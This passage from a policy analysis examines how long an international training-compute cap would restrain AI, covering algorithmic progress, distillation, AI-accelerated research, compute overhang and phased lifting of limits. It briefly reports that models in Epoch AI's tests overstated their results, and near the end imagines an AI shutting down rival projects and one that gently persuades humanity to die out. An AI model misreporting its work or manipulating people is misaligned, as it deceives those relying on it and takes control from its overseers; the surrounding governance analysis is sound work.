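| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 8.4 | 2.2 to 23 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 7.4 | 2.5 to 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 5.1 | 2.4 to 13 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 4.0 | 2.4 to 13 |
| MIRI | 20× | 3.1 | 1.7 to 13 |

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, so 10²⁸ is only an illustration. If the true number were 10²⁶, the cap would last 4.2 years if methods improved threefold a year, and two years if they improved tenfold. Methods also improve while governments negotiate, so each year of talks shortens the time the cap would last by a year.

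Governments could lower the cap as methods improved. Each tenfold cut would make the limit last another 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, or one more year if they improve tenfold. But governments could not do this many times. After two such cuts the cap would be 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in 18 days. With further cuts, inspectors would eventually have to look for single gaming computers.

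Slowing research would help more than lowering the cap. If restrictions halved the pace of research, the cap would last 16.8 years instead of 8.4. Governments would have to lower the cap another 10,000-fold to gain the same 8.4 years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a published method.

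Progress is steady in the model, but some advances come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery under a treaty could remove nearly two years of protection at once, with little warning.

The cost of cheating would fall faster than the FLOP requirement, because chips improve too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold each year. If better methods also cut the computing needed threefold each year, the cost of reaching a given ability would fall 3.9-fold a year. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $21 billion today. Five years later, an equally capable model would cost about $23 million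 to train.

### Whether progress needs large experiments

These rates come from a period when developers' compute grew every year. A cap might slow progress by preventing the experiments that produce new methods.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without various innovations. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but they could account for less than 100-fold at small scale. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, both of which help more as training runs grow.

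A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 10,000-fold improvement in the example would take 22 years. It would probably take less time under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and much of the benefit of large scale may already be available below the cap. The experiments also did not test improvements in training data, which may need less compute.

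*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them if limited to eight H100s, or to the amount of compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett counted only published experiments, and failed attempts must have used additional compute. But researchers short of compute would probably have wasted less of it.

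Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute used per innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical innovation in this group would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A treaty like MIRI's might therefore slow research more in a few years than it would have in the past, though researchers could still split a project into several smaller runs.

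Whitfill and colleagues expect a much stronger effect. In their model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. But they assume that progress depends on compute for experiments and that extra researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. Recent evidence counts against this. In the data they used, the length of software task that AI can complete was doubling every seven months. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the one company it examined.

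A cap would probably slow efforts to surpass today's best models more than efforts to match them. Developers could match them quickly by using them to write training data for smaller models, a technique called distillation, but would have no better model to learn from when trying to surpass them. Suppose today's best model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. At MIRI's estimate of 20-fold progress a year, developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would match it in 2.3 years. If progress then slowed to threefold a year, they would need another 2.1 years to reach the equivalent of 10²⁸ FLOP, or 4.4 years in all.

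### Existing models that do AI research

A training cap does not restrict existing models. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run (Barnett 2026). If one copy needed 16 H100s, the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could run more than a million copies, and each copy could work on several tasks at once. If those copies could do AI research, they could find better methods that would make the cap useless.

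MIRI's draft would ban such research but would enforce the ban mostly by tracking human specialists. Inspectors would instead have to check what people were asking existing models to do. Governments could not solve the problem by ordering developers to delete the models, because nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. The best downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

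How urgent this is depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

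The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more compute and investment, but in November its chief gave AI more of the credit.

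In its October tests, published as *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent.

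These findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments even if people still have most of the best ideas. That speedup would be enough to weaken a cap. If the pace of progress doubled, the cap would last half as long, which in the example means 4.2 years instead of 8.4.

AI researchers would also need compute for experiments. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that the rise coincided with more compute and wider use of the company's coding agent. Under a treaty, the compute available for experiments would grow more slowly or not at all.

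In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In the model, this happens only if AI becomes able to do a larger share of research tasks and each chip produces more research, with both kinds of progress outpacing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Efficiency grows fast enough if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles the work that a fixed number of chips can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings, barely above the threshold of one, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

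Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which is worrying for anyone relying on a fixed supply of chips. This result may overstate the danger, since the model leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, which a treaty would create. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also raises the possibility that even millions of AI researchers would make limited progress if nobody could divide the work among them and combine the results.

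A government adopting a cap now should therefore not count on 8.4 years unless it can also keep existing models from doing AI research.

### Whether a halt would store up a sudden jump

Critics of a halt worry about a compute overhang. If chips pile up and methods improve while a treaty forbids large training runs, developers could use all the stockpiled chips and better methods as soon as the treaty ends. AI might then make several years' worth of progress in a few months, leaving people little time to find and correct problems.

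The possible size of the jump after a halt depends on what else the treaty stops. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. The table applies that rate to a three-year halt and shows how much further developers could go afterwards, counting both extra compute and better methods.

| What continues during the halt | If methods improve 3× a year | If methods improve 10× a year |
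|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 1,728 times | 64,000 times |
| Research only | 27 times | 1,000 times |
| Chip production only | 64 times | 64 times |
| Neither | No increase | No increase |

The figure in the first row is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models. The figure in the last row is slightly too low, because developers could pool existing chips for a single run. The table still shows why supporters of a halt often also want to stop chip production and restrict research.

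More compute might not speed up research proportionally. In a model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. That would make the jump in progress smaller when a limit ended, but somebody could still immediately start a much larger training run with the stored chips.

A cap might also hide some of the jump until it was lifted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers who are short of compute have no reason to look for methods that work only at large scale, and could not test them if they found any. After the cap ended, developers might discover several such methods in quick succession.

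An overhang does not imply that a halt would make dangerous AI arrive sooner, because without the halt developers would have had chips and methods at least as good by the same date. But they would also have built weaker models along the way, which might have revealed problems while those problems were still manageable. A halt therefore has to allow enough safety work to make up for the lost experience.

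Governments could recover some of that experience by lifting the limit in steps and requiring developers to study each new generation of models before the next increase. The size of the steps would have to allow for better methods. If the limit rose tenfold a year from 10²⁴ FLOP while methods improved threefold a year, developers could build the equivalent of a 10²⁸ FLOP model in 2.7 years rather than four. To make the process last four years, governments could raise the limit only about 3.3-fold a year.

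This works only if the treaty ends by agreement. If it collapsed because a large country left or somebody discovered a secret project, every developer would have a reason to use its stored chips immediately. A halt in chip production is the best protection against that, because it reduces the possible jump in computing power however the treaty ends.

### What the extra time is worth

A delay reduces the risk from AI only if people use it well. If researchers had a 10% chance each year of solving alignment, they would have a 34% chance of solving it within four years, 59% within 8.4 years and 83% within 16.8 years. The 10% is invented, and the yearly chance might rise as the field grew. But if alignment needs decades of work, as MIRI thinks it may, even 16.8 years might not be enough.

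While the limit was in place, safety researchers could study existing models, improve inspection methods, and fit better controls to chips. They could also use AI models for this work, though governments would have to stop anyone from using the same models to find better training methods. But researchers could not test their ideas on the more powerful systems they were worried about, so some uncertainty would remain until governments raised the limit.

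Even a successful pivotal act might not delay more powerful AI for long. If an AI shut down every competing project, the people who control it might still be under pressure to build a more powerful successor quickly. They would have to agree on what that successor should aim for, and they might choose badly. In one imagined case, they choose an AI that combines everyone's wishes using a formula whose flaw nobody notices in time. The AI gives people long and happy lives, but gently persuades them to let humanity die out over a few dozen generations.

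Someone objected that an act isn't pivotal unless it buys ample time. That is stricter than Yudkowsky's definition, which also covers acts that greatly improve the odds. His older list of examples includes an AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they could each do more than 800 years of thinking in one month. Under a training cap, researchers would work at normal speed, and governments would have to start funding safety work early for them to get much done in four years.
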